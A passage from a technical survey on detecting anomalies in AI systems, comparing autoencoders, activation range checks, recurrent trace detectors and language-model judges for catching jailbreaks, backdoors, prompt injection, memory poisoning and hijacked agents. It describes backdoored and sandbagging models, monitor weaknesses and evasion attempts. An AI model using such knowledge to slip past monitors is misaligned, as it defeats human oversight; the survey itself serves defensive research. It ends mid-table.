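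Removing the autoencoder hurt detection less. Liang and colleagues replaced it with a rule that raises an alarm if any layer's probability exceeds the highest value in a set of safe inputs, and the AUROC was then 0.71 to 0.88. This comparison may overstate the autoencoder's benefit, because AUROC measures how well a detector ranks inputs, and a yes-or-no rule cannot rank them finely. Averaging the probabilities across layers would be a fairer baseline. The autoencoder probably still helps. The probabilities for safe and attacked inputs overlap in every layer, so some of the evidence must lie in how they vary from layer to layer.

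The classifier could also be separating inputs partly by the style of the request rather than by its harmfulness. The safe training inputs were questions about what a picture shows, while the unsafe ones were mostly requests for instructions or harmful text, from a different collection. The SEED-Bench test similarly compares picture questions with disguised harmful requests. The far larger errors on MM-Vet2 are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. A stricter test would include harmless requests for instructions, as well as harmless inputs with the same scrambling or pixel changes as the attacks.

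Liang and colleagues also did not test an adaptive attacker, as they acknowledge. An attacker with access to the watched model could try to lower the layer probabilities directly.

### Matching the watched model's output

Squared error doesn't account for whether a difference between the input and its reconstruction matters to the watched model. This is a serious weakness against manipulated images, where tiny changes to the pixels make a classifier give the wrong label. An autoencoder that reconstructs the image accurately may reproduce those changes too, and because they are so small, its error will be low whether or not it does.

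Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, therefore changed the training goal. Let M(x) be the probabilities that the watched classifier gives to its possible labels. Their autoencoder learns to produce a rebuilt image x̂ for which the classifier gives nearly the same probabilities:

loss = average over normal images of KL(M(x) ‖ M(x̂)), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

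The classifier's weights stay fixed. After training, the same KL divergence is the anomaly score. Suppose the classifier gives an ordinary photograph a probability of 0.90 for "cat" and 0.10 for "dog", and gives the rebuilt version 0.88 and 0.12. The score is about 0.002. If the rebuilt version instead gets 0.20 and 0.80, the score is about 1.15.

The rebuilt image need not resemble the original and can look like noise. Vacanti and Van Looveren argue that this is an advantage, because an attacker fits the pixel changes very precisely to the original image, and those changes lose their effect when the autoencoder produces a quite different image. The classifier's label for the rebuilt image can then replace its wrong label for the attacked image.

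The output-matching autoencoder was tested on small colour photographs with a classifier that was normally 93% accurate. Two strong attacks, Carlini-Wagner and SLIDE, reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. Rebuilding the attacked images with an ordinary squared-error autoencoder raised accuracy to only about 17%, while the output-matching autoencoder raised it to 80–82%. On handwritten digits, the two autoencoders differed by less than half a percentage point, so the output-matching loss mattered only on the harder images.

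As a detector, the output-matching autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.93 against Carlini-Wagner and 0.89 against SLIDE when the attacker knew the classifier but not the autoencoder. When the attacker knew both, the AUROC fell to 0.77 and 0.73. Even these lower figures may be optimistic, because the attacks in that test only tried to make the classifier mislabel the rebuilt image. An attacker trying to avoid an alarm would try to keep the anomaly score low.

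The score can also help separate harmful inputs from merely unusual ones. Vacanti and Van Looveren applied blur, noise and other ordinary damage to the photographs. Images that the classifier then mislabelled had average scores about three to six times as high as those whose label did not change. A squared-error score has no such link to the classifier's mistakes. But if the classifier gives the same wrong answer for the input image and the rebuilt one, the score is low and the detector raises no alarm.

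The method is available in Alibi Detect, an open-source library from Seldon. Its documentation page, *Adversarial Auto-Encoder*, gives the squared-error term a default weight of zero, so the standard version matches only outputs. Despite the name, it is not the adversarial autoencoder that Beggel and colleagues used. Seldon describes it as working well on images and tables of numbers. Applying it to a language model would be harder, because the decoder would have to produce text, or a substitute for it, from which the model makes the same predictions.

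### Activation ranges instead of an autoencoder

Developers who can record activations may not need a second network. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) runs normal data through the watched model and records the range in which each neuron's output usually falls, typically leaving out the most extreme 1% at each end. The anomaly score of a new input is the number of neurons outside their range. A developer might set an alarm to go off when 10% of the neurons are outside their range.

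A range check applied directly to the two features of the earlier example makes the opposite mistakes to the autoencoder. It flags (6, 6), because both figures are beyond 3, and passes (2, −1), because each figure is ordinary on its own. But the check can also be applied to neurons, each of which computes a mixture of its inputs. If one neuron happens to compute something close to x₁ − x₂, the check catches (2, −1) as well. With hundreds of neurons, the check covers many different mixtures.

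On 12 sets of tabular data, the average AUROC was 0.79 for the weakest of three versions of RangeAD. The best of 18 competing methods was an autoencoder, at 0.76. RangeAD was also about 100 times faster than the autoencoder, not counting the watched model's own computation, which has to happen anyway. Hinkamp and colleagues also tested it on images and sound, with these AUROCs:

| Normal data and anomalies | RangeAD | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
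|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, optical illusions | 0.989–0.995 | 0.999 | 0.947 |
| Everyday photographs, pictures of space | 0.909–0.963 | 0.498 | 0.186 |
| City sounds, gunshots | 0.880–0.914 | 0.694 | 0.800 |

An isolation forest is an older method that splits the data at random and measures how few splits it takes to separate a record from the rest. It scored highest on the optical illusions by a small margin, and did no better than guessing on the pictures of space. The autoencoder's score of 0.186 on the space pictures means it rebuilt them much better than everyday photographs, presumably because large dark areas are easy to rebuild.

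These comparisons are not quite even, because the autoencoder worked on the raw inputs while RangeAD used the activations of a model that had already learned from labelled data. For the images, the autoencoder also had only a tenth of the normal data because of memory limits. Part of RangeAD's lead may therefore come from using activations rather than from its scoring method. However, on the tabular data RangeAD beat almost every competitor even when the watched network still had its random starting weights, so knowledge from the labels cannot fully explain the lead.

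Range checks can also work on language models if they measure activations along the right directions. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) study models fine-tuned (trained further) from a public base model. They subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and find the 40 directions per layer in which the difference has the largest effect. Their monitor records how strongly activations normally point along each direction and raises an alarm when a token falls outside that range. Across nine kinds of backdoored model, it flagged 93–100% of inputs containing the trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal inputs.

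If n normal inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the last one sets a new high or low in a given direction is at most 2/n. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1% only after about 256,000 normal inputs, though the actual rate can fall much sooner. The monitor widens a range after every alarm, so a second use of the same trigger may pass as normal unless a person reviews the first use and reverses the change.

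A range check is a sensible first method for anyone who can read activations. It takes almost no training and is likely to do well when anomalies push individual neurons to extreme values. An autoencoder is worth the extra training when every value is ordinary and only the combination is odd, as with (2, −1). For example, in the jailbreak experiment, the autoencoder beat Liang and colleagues' highest-value rule, a one-sided range check, on the same numbers. Anyone without access to activations has to rely on inputs, outputs or traces, for which an autoencoder is still a reasonable choice.

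### A second language model as the reference

At the costly end, the network that does the rebuilding is itself a full language model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a suspect model and a public model that they assume to be clean, usually from the same family. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. For any new prompt, the anomaly score is the remaining gap between the two, added up over the layers:

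s(x) = Σ ‖h_ref(x) − h_sus(x)‖

Here h_ref and h_sus are the activations of the reference and the suspect at the last token of the prompt. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the activations.

The method has no bottleneck. It relies on the ordinary prompts not containing whatever triggers the hidden behaviour, so the reference model learns the suspect model's ordinary processing but has no examples from which to learn the hidden behaviour. If that behaviour also appears on common prompts, the reference model learns it too, and the gap between the two models closes.

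Haselhorst and colleagues audited 12 suspect models, scoring the same 518 groups of ten prompts for each. They had planted a backdoor in one model that made it quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter did not trigger the backdoor, but their average score was about six standard deviations above the pool's average. An auditor can therefore notice the topic without guessing the exact trigger.

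The evaluation measured how near the top of the ranking the relevant groups came, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With the direction-only score, results for the eight backdoored models ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. A model trained to do badly on multiple-choice tests unless it received a password scored 0.87. A model that had learned to cheat automatic graders scored 1.0, but its further training had consisted almost entirely of graded tasks, so its result may reflect that training rather than the cheating. Political censorship in two Chinese models was hard to detect, at 0.30 and 0.22 compared with 0.16 for a random order.

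The method also resisted one attempt to evade it. Haselhorst and colleagues retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for activations that differed from the clean model's. The signal weakened, but the backdoor then worked on fewer than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. The result is encouraging, though it covers only one backdoor and one way of hiding it.

The method adds considerable computation, because each suspect model needs its own training run and scoring a prompt means running two language models instead of one. The suspect models were all fairly small, with 7 to 9 billion weights. For two of the backdoors, using a clean model from a different family cut the ranking score from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. If the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, no related topic will help reveal it, although prompts that contain the string still score high.

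Haselhorst and colleagues did not compare their method with an autoencoder, and the two suit different jobs. Their method produces a ranking for a person to study rather than an alarm, so it is best for inspecting a downloaded model before use, when the model is under suspicion and a clean related model is available. A company monitoring thousands of live sessions a day with a model it already trusts would find it hard to justify running a second language model on every prompt unless detectors that need less computation had clearly failed.

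## Training a recurrent network on sequences of actions

A list of totals for each session does not record the order of events. An agent produces the same totals whether it asks for approval before or after paying. A recurrent network reads the steps in order, so it can score two such sessions differently.

### How the network carries memory

The memory is a list of numbers, h, that the network updates after every step. Let xₜ be the numbers that describe step t. Leaving out constants, a GRU computes:

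zₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁)

rₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁)

cₜ = tanh(W₃xₜ + U₃(rₜ · hₜ₋₁))

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + zₜ · cₜ

The W and U terms are learned weights, σ is the sigmoid, and tanh maps any number to the range −1 to 1. The dot multiplies two lists element by element. The list cₜ is a proposed new memory. The update gate zₜ sets how much of the proposal replaces the old memory, and the reset gate rₜ sets how much of the old memory goes into the proposal. The weights are the same at every step, so one network can process traces of any length.

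Suppose one number in the memory is 0.9 after a user asks for a payment, and each of the next ten steps proposes 0 as its new value. The number falls to 0.74 if the update gate is 0.02, but to 0.03 if the gate is 0.3. In the second case, by the time the agent pays, almost nothing in the memory distinguishes a requested payment from an unrequested one. Training adjusts the weights so that the gates preserve whatever helps with the network's task. Real networks usually spread information about the request over many numbers.

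An LSTM also keeps a second list of numbers, the cell state. It has separate gates for keeping old information and adding new information, so it can keep the old in full while adding the new. In a GRU, adding more new information means keeping less of the old.

### Predicting the next step

In the first kind of detector, the network assigns a probability p to every possible next step, and the step the agent then takes gets an anomaly score of −ln p. After an agent opens an invoice, for example, the network might assign a probability of 0.6 to looking up the supplier and 0.001 to e-mailing a stranger. Looking up the supplier would then score 0.5, and e-mailing a stranger would score 6.9.

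*WADE* (2026) applies this method to WebAssembly, compiled code that runs in web browsers and on servers. Its two LSTM layers learn the usual order of function calls from harmless runs. The network resets its memory to zero before each run.

Agents suit this method in one respect, because they choose from a short list of actions. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) counts between 6 and 42 distinct actions in the traces it studies. Instead of an LSTM, it uses a simpler predictor called a finite-state machine, which is a map of states and the moves between them. Runs that fitted the map badly were more likely to fail, and a monitor based on the map flagged failing runs of a coding agent before they finished. The main attraction of next-step prediction is this early warning, which lets a company stop an agent before it does more damage.

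A detector that reads only tool names has little information about how the agent used each tool. For example, a payment to a thief and a payment to a landlord can be calls to the same tool with different arguments. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested the effect of this missing information on RAS-Eval, a collection of attacked and harmless agent sessions. A classifier that received tool names, response lengths and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments had an AUROC of 0.64. When it received the text of the arguments and responses instead, its AUROC was 0.92. The classifier was a graph network trained on labelled attacks, but a recurrent detector that reads only tool names would lack the same information.

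Developers can include the text by turning each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The network then predicts the next embedding, and the score is the squared distance between the predicted and actual embeddings. This creates a new difficulty when two different steps are equally normal. If their embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the prediction with the lowest average score is (0.5, 0.5), which gives both normal steps a score of 0.5.

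More context in each step's label can also help. *Chain-Aware Encoding for Microservice Trace Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses records of web services calling one another. Its LSTM missed 26 of 690 unusual call paths when each call had a plain label, but only 6 when the label included the chain of calls leading to it. An ordinary autoencoder that received only totals did much worse than both versions of the LSTM.

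### Rebuilding a whole trace

The other kind of detector is a recurrent autoencoder. An encoder reads the trace to the end, and its final memory serves as the code. A decoder starts from that code and produces the steps again, one at a time. The usual anomaly score is the average squared error over the n steps:

s = (1/n) Σ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖²

For example, a customer-service agent might be handling a refund when it reads an e-mail with planted instructions. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses three numbers for each step, which show whether the agent reads records, changes records, or sends data to a stranger. The rebuilt values are invented but plausible for a network trained on normal refunds.

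| Step | Encoded | Rebuilt | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | (1, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.02 |
| Read the customer's e-mail | (1, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.02 |
| Send the customer list to a stranger | (0, 0, 1) | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 1.52 |
| Issue the refund | (0, 1, 0) | (0.1, 0.9, 0) | 0.02 |
| Close the ticket | (0, 1, 0) | (0.1, 0.9, 0) | 0.02 |

In normal refunds, the third step sometimes checks the refund policy and sometimes issues the refund, so the decoder's output for that step is a mixture of reading records and changing them. The decoder was trained on no examples of data going to strangers. The session's score is 1.60/5 = 0.32, far above the 0.02 of a typical refund.

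If the same bad step occurs in a session of 40 steps, and each of the other 39 has an error of 0.02, the average falls to 0.06. A harmless session in which every step is slightly unusual, with an error of 0.07 each, would then score higher than the theft, so any threshold low enough to catch the theft would also flag the harmless session.

Scoring each session by its worst step would fix this example, since the theft would score 1.52 and the harmless session 0.07. But long sessions have more chances to contain one odd step. If 1% of normal steps exceed the threshold independently, 5% of normal five-step sessions trigger an alarm, and 33% of normal 40-step sessions do. A compromise is to average the few worst steps, or to use a higher threshold for longer sessions.

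Averaging does even more damage when it happens before the detector processes the trace. *Trajectory Guard* first tried a simpler design that averaged the embeddings of all the steps in a plan and passed the result to standard detectors. The best of these, a variational autoencoder, caught 57% of the anomalous plans and had an F1 score of 0.69. Averaging erases the order of the steps, and no later stage can recover that order.

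### Execution figures, text or both

LumiMAS provides the most detailed evidence on which inputs to give a recurrent autoencoder. Solomon and colleagues collected over 2,000 normal runs of each of seven applications and trained a separate set of detectors for each one. In each application, three to five agents worked together on a job such as planning a trip or writing an Instagram post.

The execution autoencoder receives 35 figures for each agent's turn, including running time, token counts, tool failures and repeated actions. The semantic autoencoder receives a 384-number embedding of each output from the agents' language model. Both use LSTMs that read the sequence forwards and backwards, so they can score a record only once it is complete. The combined autoencoder, which rebuilds the codes from the other two, is not recurrent.

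Solomon and colleagues caused most of the failures themselves. For direct prompt injection, they added hostile instructions to the user's request. One version made the agents produce output in an invalid format and waste time on retries, and another supplied false information. A third was a backdoor that changed an agent's behaviour when the agent's name matched a condition. For indirect injection, they set up web pages that told the agent to keep following links. For memory poisoning, they put false information in a database that the agents consulted. Two other applications used difficult questions to prompt invented answers (hallucination) and social stereotypes (bias).

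Each test set contained 100 failed and 100 normal runs. The threshold was the one that gave the best F1 score on a separate set of 200 runs, half of them failures. The table gives recall, then the false-alarm rate, for agents running on GPT-4o mini. The last column shows a variant that feeds the execution figures and the text into a single autoencoder from the start.

| Failure | Execution | Semantic | Combined | Merged from the start |
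|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 64%, 13% | 63%, 20% | 65%, 12% | 68%, 33% |
| Bias | 63%, 46% | 67%, 44% | 65%, 33% | 62%, 40% |
| Direct injection (three attacks) | 83%, 40% | 86%, 23% | 84%, 24% | 87%, 17% |
| Indirect injection | 97%, 9% | 91%, 9% | 94%, 6% | 99%, 3% |
| Memory poisoning | 80%, 75% | 71%, 28% | 61%, 65% | 82%, 38% |
| Average, counting each attack | 79%, 38% | 79%, 25% | 77%, 27% | 82%, 23% |

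The combined detector's average recall was 0.768 and its average false-alarm rate was 0.267. Both averages count direct injection three times, once for each direct-injection attack. Solomon and colleagues call this detector the most stable of the three, but its results on memory poisoning contradict that. Its recall there was 0.608 and its false-alarm rate was 0.654, so it flagged normal runs slightly more often than poisoned ones. False entries in a database change what the agents write, but not necessarily how long they take. The execution autoencoder was close to useless on this attack, and its code probably made the combined detector worse.

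The semantic autoencoder alone did slightly better than the combined one on average over the same seven tests. The merged version did better still, although it raised many more false alarms on the hallucination test. With only 100 failures per test, a recall of 77% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the small differences in the table mean little, but the memory-poisoning result is too large to dismiss.

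The best detector also depended on which language model the agents used. With o3-mini, which produced shorter logs, the execution autoencoder caught 76% of biased runs with 15% false alarms, far better than with GPT-4o mini. But on hallucinations, the combined detector's false-alarm rate rose from 12% to 38%. A developer who changes the underlying model should compare the detectors again.

A false-alarm rate of 27% is too high for most live services. In one set of runs, the second stage of LumiMAS, in which a language model rereads flagged logs, cut the combined detector's average false-alarm rate from 28% to 10%. Average recall also fell, from 76% to 68%, because the language model misclassified some real failures as harmless.

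LogBERT, an older detector for computer logs, scored higher than the combined detector on two attacks. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it learns to fill in hidden events in normal logs. On indirect injection, its F1 score was 0.960, against 0.941 for the combined detector. The link-following attack changed the order of events, which LogBERT uses to detect anomalies. But the gap is within the variation between training runs, and the merged autoencoder scored higher still, at 0.982. LogBERT's lead was larger on memory poisoning, at 0.765 against 0.536. Elsewhere it was much weaker, and it flagged 87% of the normal runs in the bias test.

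### When the application changes

Solomon and colleagues also changed the trip-planning application without retraining the detector. Rewording one agent's description had little effect, raising the false-alarm rate from 25% to 27% and lowering recall from 95% to 90%. Giving the agents a new weather tool raised the false-alarm rate to 89%. Recall rose to 100%, but only because the detector flagged nearly everything.

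Retraining the network took less than five minutes on a consumer graphics card, or 68 minutes on an ordinary processor. Collecting new normal runs is likely to take more work, because somebody has to run the changed application many times and check the results.

### Checking a plan against its task

LumiMAS has no separate test of whether a plan suits the task, while *Trajectory Guard*, which Laksh Advani developed, learns this in training. One part of its network turns the user's task into a list of 128 numbers, v. A GRU reads the embeddings of the planned steps and produces another list of 128 numbers, u, from which a second GRU rebuilds the steps. The loss has two parts:

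loss = max(0, ‖v − u‖ − ‖v − u′‖ + 1) + 0.5 × reconstruction error

Here u′ is the code of a plan for some other task. The first part of the loss is zero only when the other plan is at least 1 further from the task than the right plan. If the right plan is at a distance of 0.4 and the other at 1.1, this part is 0.3, and training pulls the right plan closer to the task and pushes the other away. The mismatched plans come from the same training batch, so training needs no labelled anomalies.

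Advani trained the network on 5,752 normal traces. Some were lists of plain-language commands from customer-service tasks, and others were sequences of tool calls. GPT-5 made anomalies for testing by inserting one to three unsuitable steps into normal traces. For example, it added the step "Search for new applications to download" to a plan to check roaming charges and upgrade a phone. The F1 score was 0.88 on the plain-language traces and 0.94 on the tool calls. Precision and recall over both sets imply a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

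These are good results on a fairly easy test. The inserted steps are out of place, whereas a competent attacker would choose steps that suit the task. Inserting steps also makes a trace longer, so a detector could gain some accuracy from length alone.

Advani also trained the network with each part of the loss separately. On a validation set with the same kind of synthetic anomalies, the F1 score was 0.75 for rebuilding alone, 0.82 for matching plans to tasks alone, and 0.92 for both together. Rebuilding the steps in order was only modestly better than the variational autoencoder that took averages as input, which scored 0.69, although the two scores come from different test sets. Comparing the plan with the task contributed more, but developers can't make this comparison if they log only an agent's actions and not the request behind them.

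Advani then tested the detector on two outside datasets, where it caught 86% of 3,802 attacked traces from RAS-Eval and 92% of 184 logs from Who&When, a collection of failures in groups of agents. Neither dataset contained normal traces, as Abbasi and colleagues point out in their audit, so the false-alarm rate on them is unknown. A detector that flagged everything unfamiliar, much as LumiMAS did after the weather tool was added, would have caught 100% of both.

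A fuller test was possible on RAS-Eval because Zavrak found 605 harmless sessions with tool calls in the collection. A standard tree-based classifier trained on labelled sessions caught 93% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 7% of the harmless sessions. However, all the attacked sessions came from one language model and the harmless ones from eight, so the classifier may have picked up differences in writing style.

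*Trajectory Guard* gets worse as traces grow. Its F1 score was 0.96 on traces of two to five steps and 0.87 on those of 11 or more. The GRU compresses every trace, whatever its length, into 128 numbers, so it rebuilds long normal traces less accurately and raises more false alarms. *Automata from Agent Traces* describes agents that take tens to hundreds of steps per task, well beyond the range where the detector did best. Advani suggests adding attention, which would let the decoder draw on individual steps instead of a single summary. Splitting a long trace into overlapping windows is another option, but the detector could not then connect distant steps.

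### Asking a language model to judge the trace

The main alternative is to give the trace to a language model and ask whether anything is wrong. This requires no training on normal data, and the model can explain its answer. Advani compared *Trajectory Guard* with four such judges:

| Detector | F1, synthetic anomalies | Recall, RAS-Eval | Recall, Who&When | Time per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
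| *Trajectory Guard* | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 735 ms |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 557 ms |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 892 ms |

The recurrent network was at least 17 times as fast, but Gemini 1.5 Flash was more accurate in all three tests. Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Phi-3-mini all date from 2024, so a current judge would probably have a larger lead in accuracy. Speed is also a weaker advantage than it looks, because an agent often spends several seconds on each step and most companies could tolerate another half-second before a risky action. The difference in cost matters more when a service handles millions of traces.

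Solomon and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge, showing it each agent's input and output separately. It was far better than LumiMAS at detecting bias, catching 93% of the biased runs with 11% false alarms. It also did better than LumiMAS on memory poisoning, and the smaller GPT-4o mini did better still, with 82% recall and 11% false alarms. But GPT-4o flagged 87% of normal runs when tested on indirect injection, and it caught only 21% of hallucinations. The combined LumiMAS detector took 0.06 seconds per run on average, while the faster of the two kinds of judge took about 8 seconds.

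The advantage also changed with the software used to build the agents. In a version of the trip planner built with LangGraph, a different agent framework, GPT-4o caught 92–100% of direct injections and raised false alarms on 8–10% of normal runs. The semantic autoencoder nearly matched it, but the combined autoencoder raised false alarms on 38% of normal runs. In a story-writing application, the combined autoencoder had 99% recall and 1% false alarms, while GPT-4o falsely flagged 26% of normal runs.

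Tests with 2026 models suggest that a judge's instructions matter a lot. For *OpenClawBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected tool-using sessions in which agents made process errors, such as changing an outside file before checking their facts. Without examples or training, GPT-5.4 caught 81% of the faulty sessions but also flagged about 35% of the normal ones. Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model, caught the same share of faulty sessions after fine-tuning on labelled sessions, with a false alarm rate of about 7%.

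The comparison favours the smaller model, because another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, labelled both its training and test data. On 300 sessions labelled by people, adding a written guide to the types of error raised GPT-5.4's F1 score from 0.29 to 0.56 and MiniMax-M3's from 0.30 to 0.70. Only 25 of the 300 sessions were faulty, so these scores are imprecise, but the improvements are large. Much of the over-flagging seems to come from judges lacking a clear definition of an error.

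A judge's accuracy also depends on what it reads. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge with 14 billion weights that read only the request and the reply could not detect these faults. It flagged 34–76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs at the same rate. When instructed to check every step, the same model caught all the faults of these four types and flagged none of 100 clean runs. Real agents' logs are messier than those of a scripted support desk, so this result is close to a best case.

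Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck for detecting hijacking. It has a language model read the user's request and the agent's actions, then judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. They ran it on Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It reached an AUROC of 0.930 on recorded agent runs without any training on them. But with Llama and the standard decision rule, fewer than one in ten alarms would be real if 2% of sessions were hijacked. The 2026 tests mostly compare judges with each other or with classifiers trained on labelled data, so they don't establish how a recurrent autoencoder would compare with the best current judge.

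A fine-tuned judge can also locate the error, which a single reconstruction score for a whole session cannot do. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made about 32,000 faulty traces by inserting an error into a correct trace and having a language model continue from there. The errors included wrong actions, pointless loops and continuing after the task was finished or had become impossible. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on these traces and an equal number of correct ones.

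The resulting detector caught 82% of the faulty traces and identified the faulty step in 54% of cases. The comparison models, which were not fine-tuned, identified the step in fewer than 10%. None of them had more than 8 billion weights, so the experiment does not support the paper's broader conclusion that general-purpose language models cannot do this job. When the training data left out tasks in simulated physical environments, the detection rate on those tasks barely fell, but the share of errors located correctly dropped from 53% to 38%. An agent that can return to the step before the error does not have to restart the whole task, so locating errors more accurately would save money as well as analysts' time.

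Commercial services combine fast detectors with slower reasoning. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that first runs statistical checks and small machine-learning models over agents' logs. A reasoning stage then analyses the flagged sessions and outputs a decision with an explanation, and a third stage inspects individual tool calls. The overview gives no recall or false-alarm rate. The analysis runs separately from the agent to avoid slowing it down, so an alarm may appear after a harmful payment has gone through.

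## Setting the alarm threshold

Whether a detector is useful can depend on where developers set its alarm threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. Developers can set the threshold using only the detector's scores on normal behaviour, or tune it on labelled attacks and failures.

### Using normal scores only

The simplest method is to score normal records that developers kept out of training and set the threshold at a percentile of those scores. At the 99th percentile, for example, 1% of those records would raise an alarm. Scores from the training records would make the threshold too low, because the network usually reconstructs those records better than new ones.

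Estimating a high percentile of normal scores accurately takes a lot of data. With 100 normal records, the highest score is the natural threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 3%. With 10,000 records and the threshold at the 100th highest score, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. Both ranges assume that the records are independent, so near-copies make the estimate less certain.

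The choice of percentile is partly a guess. *ContraLog* used the 95th on three collections of computer logs, but a later search using the test labels found that the best values were between 96.1 and 97.9. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) found that the 95th and 99th percentiles could work about as well as thresholds tuned on labelled faults if clean normal data were available.

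For very low false-alarm rates, developers can fit a formula to the normal scores and extrapolate. Stocco and colleagues did this in SelfOracle, their detector for self-driving cars. They argue that raw counts are unreliable at the extremes, because few or no normal scores lie beyond a high threshold and the estimated false-alarm rate would wrongly be zero. They assume that the error of each pixel follows a bell curve. The average squared error of an image then roughly follows a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values and has a longer tail on the right:

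f(x) = βᵅ xᵅ⁻¹ e^(−βx) / Γ(α)

Here α sets the shape of the curve, β is the rate, which sets its scale, and Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The mean is α/β. For one autoencoder, the best fit was α = 15 and β = 392, so the mean error was about 0.038. The threshold is the value that a normal error exceeds with the chosen probability. It is 0.056 for 5% false alarms and 0.065 for 1%.

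*Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (2025) describes another common rule, which sets the threshold a fixed number of standard deviations above the mean score for normal data. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the false alarm rate would be 0.13% if the scores followed a bell curve and about 0.56% if they followed SelfOracle's gamma distribution.

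In *MARMOT*, Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) found that no standard formula fitted the scores from some of the driving monitors they compared, so they set each threshold in proportion to the highest score in the training data. This is easy to calculate, but a single odd record can move the threshold a long way. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) describes an alternative called peaks-over-threshold, which fits a formula only to the highest scores and makes no strong assumption about the rest.

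The same paper describes flagging a fixed share of records, based on a guess about how common anomalies are. This is risky when attackers control the number of attacks. If the detector always flags the top 1% of sessions and 3% of sessions are attacks, it misses at least two thirds of the attacks.

### Tuning on labelled attacks

With labelled examples, developers can try many thresholds and keep the one with the best F1 score. Researchers often do this on the test set itself, which *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) describes as a standard way to compare detectors without the choice of threshold affecting the result. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how a detector would perform in use. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) calls the resulting F1 score an upper limit, and *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software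 Logs* (2026) presents its tuned scores only as an example of what could be possible.

Tuning the threshold on a separate labelled set is more realistic, though *K^4* (2025), a paper on computer logs, calls even this "an unrealistic luxury in real deployments". Such tuning also weakens any claim about detecting novel attacks. For LumiMAS, Solomon and colleagues tuned each threshold on failures of the same type as those in the test, so a new kind of attack might produce scores just below the threshold.

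The tuning data also contained equal numbers of normal and failed runs, which affected the choice of threshold. The F1 score can be written as:

F1 = 2 × detected failures / (2 × detected failures + false alarms + missed failures)

When half the runs are failures, a detector that flags every run has an F1 score of 0.67. On memory poisoning, LumiMAS's execution autoencoder scored 0.63 and its combined detector 0.54, both lower than this. Choosing the threshold that maximises F1 can therefore produce a very low threshold when a detector barely separates failures from normal runs.

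The table compares a threshold with roughly the execution autoencoder's results on memory poisoning and an invented stricter one.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1, half failures | F1, 2% failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 75% | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Strict | 30% | 5% | 0.44 | 0.16 |

Tuning on the balanced set would select the low threshold, although the strict one has the better F1 score when failures are rare. This probably explains some of LumiMAS's high false-alarm rates.

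The threshold for *Trajectory Guard* has a similar weakness. Advani chose the value with the best F1 score on anomalies from the same GPT-5 process as the synthetic test anomalies, so the F1 scores on that test measure how well the detector finds familiar kinds of anomaly. Advani acknowledges a risk of circularity and points to the results on the two outside datasets. Those attacks weren't used to set the threshold, so they are a better test of whether the detector can find new kinds of anomaly. But without normal traces from the same sources, the results can't show whether the threshold was suitable for those sources.

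To support a claim about novel attacks, it is better to set the threshold on normal data and keep it fixed when scoring the attacks.

### Predicting a self-driving car's failures

SelfOracle is an early and unusually well-documented test of thresholds set this way. Stocco and colleagues ran 72 two-lap simulations, one for each combination of three driving networks, three tracks and eight conditions. One condition was the sunny weather of the training laps, and the other seven had bad weather, a day-night cycle, or both.

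The detectors were the LSTM and four autoencoders, which each rebuilt one camera image at a time. They had to raise an alarm during a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The table gives the totals for all three driving networks. Each pair of false-alarm rates lists familiar weather first and unfamiliar conditions second.

| Detector | AUROC | Missed, 5% setting | False alarms, 5% setting | Missed, 1% setting | False alarms, 1% setting |
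|---|---|---|---|---|---|
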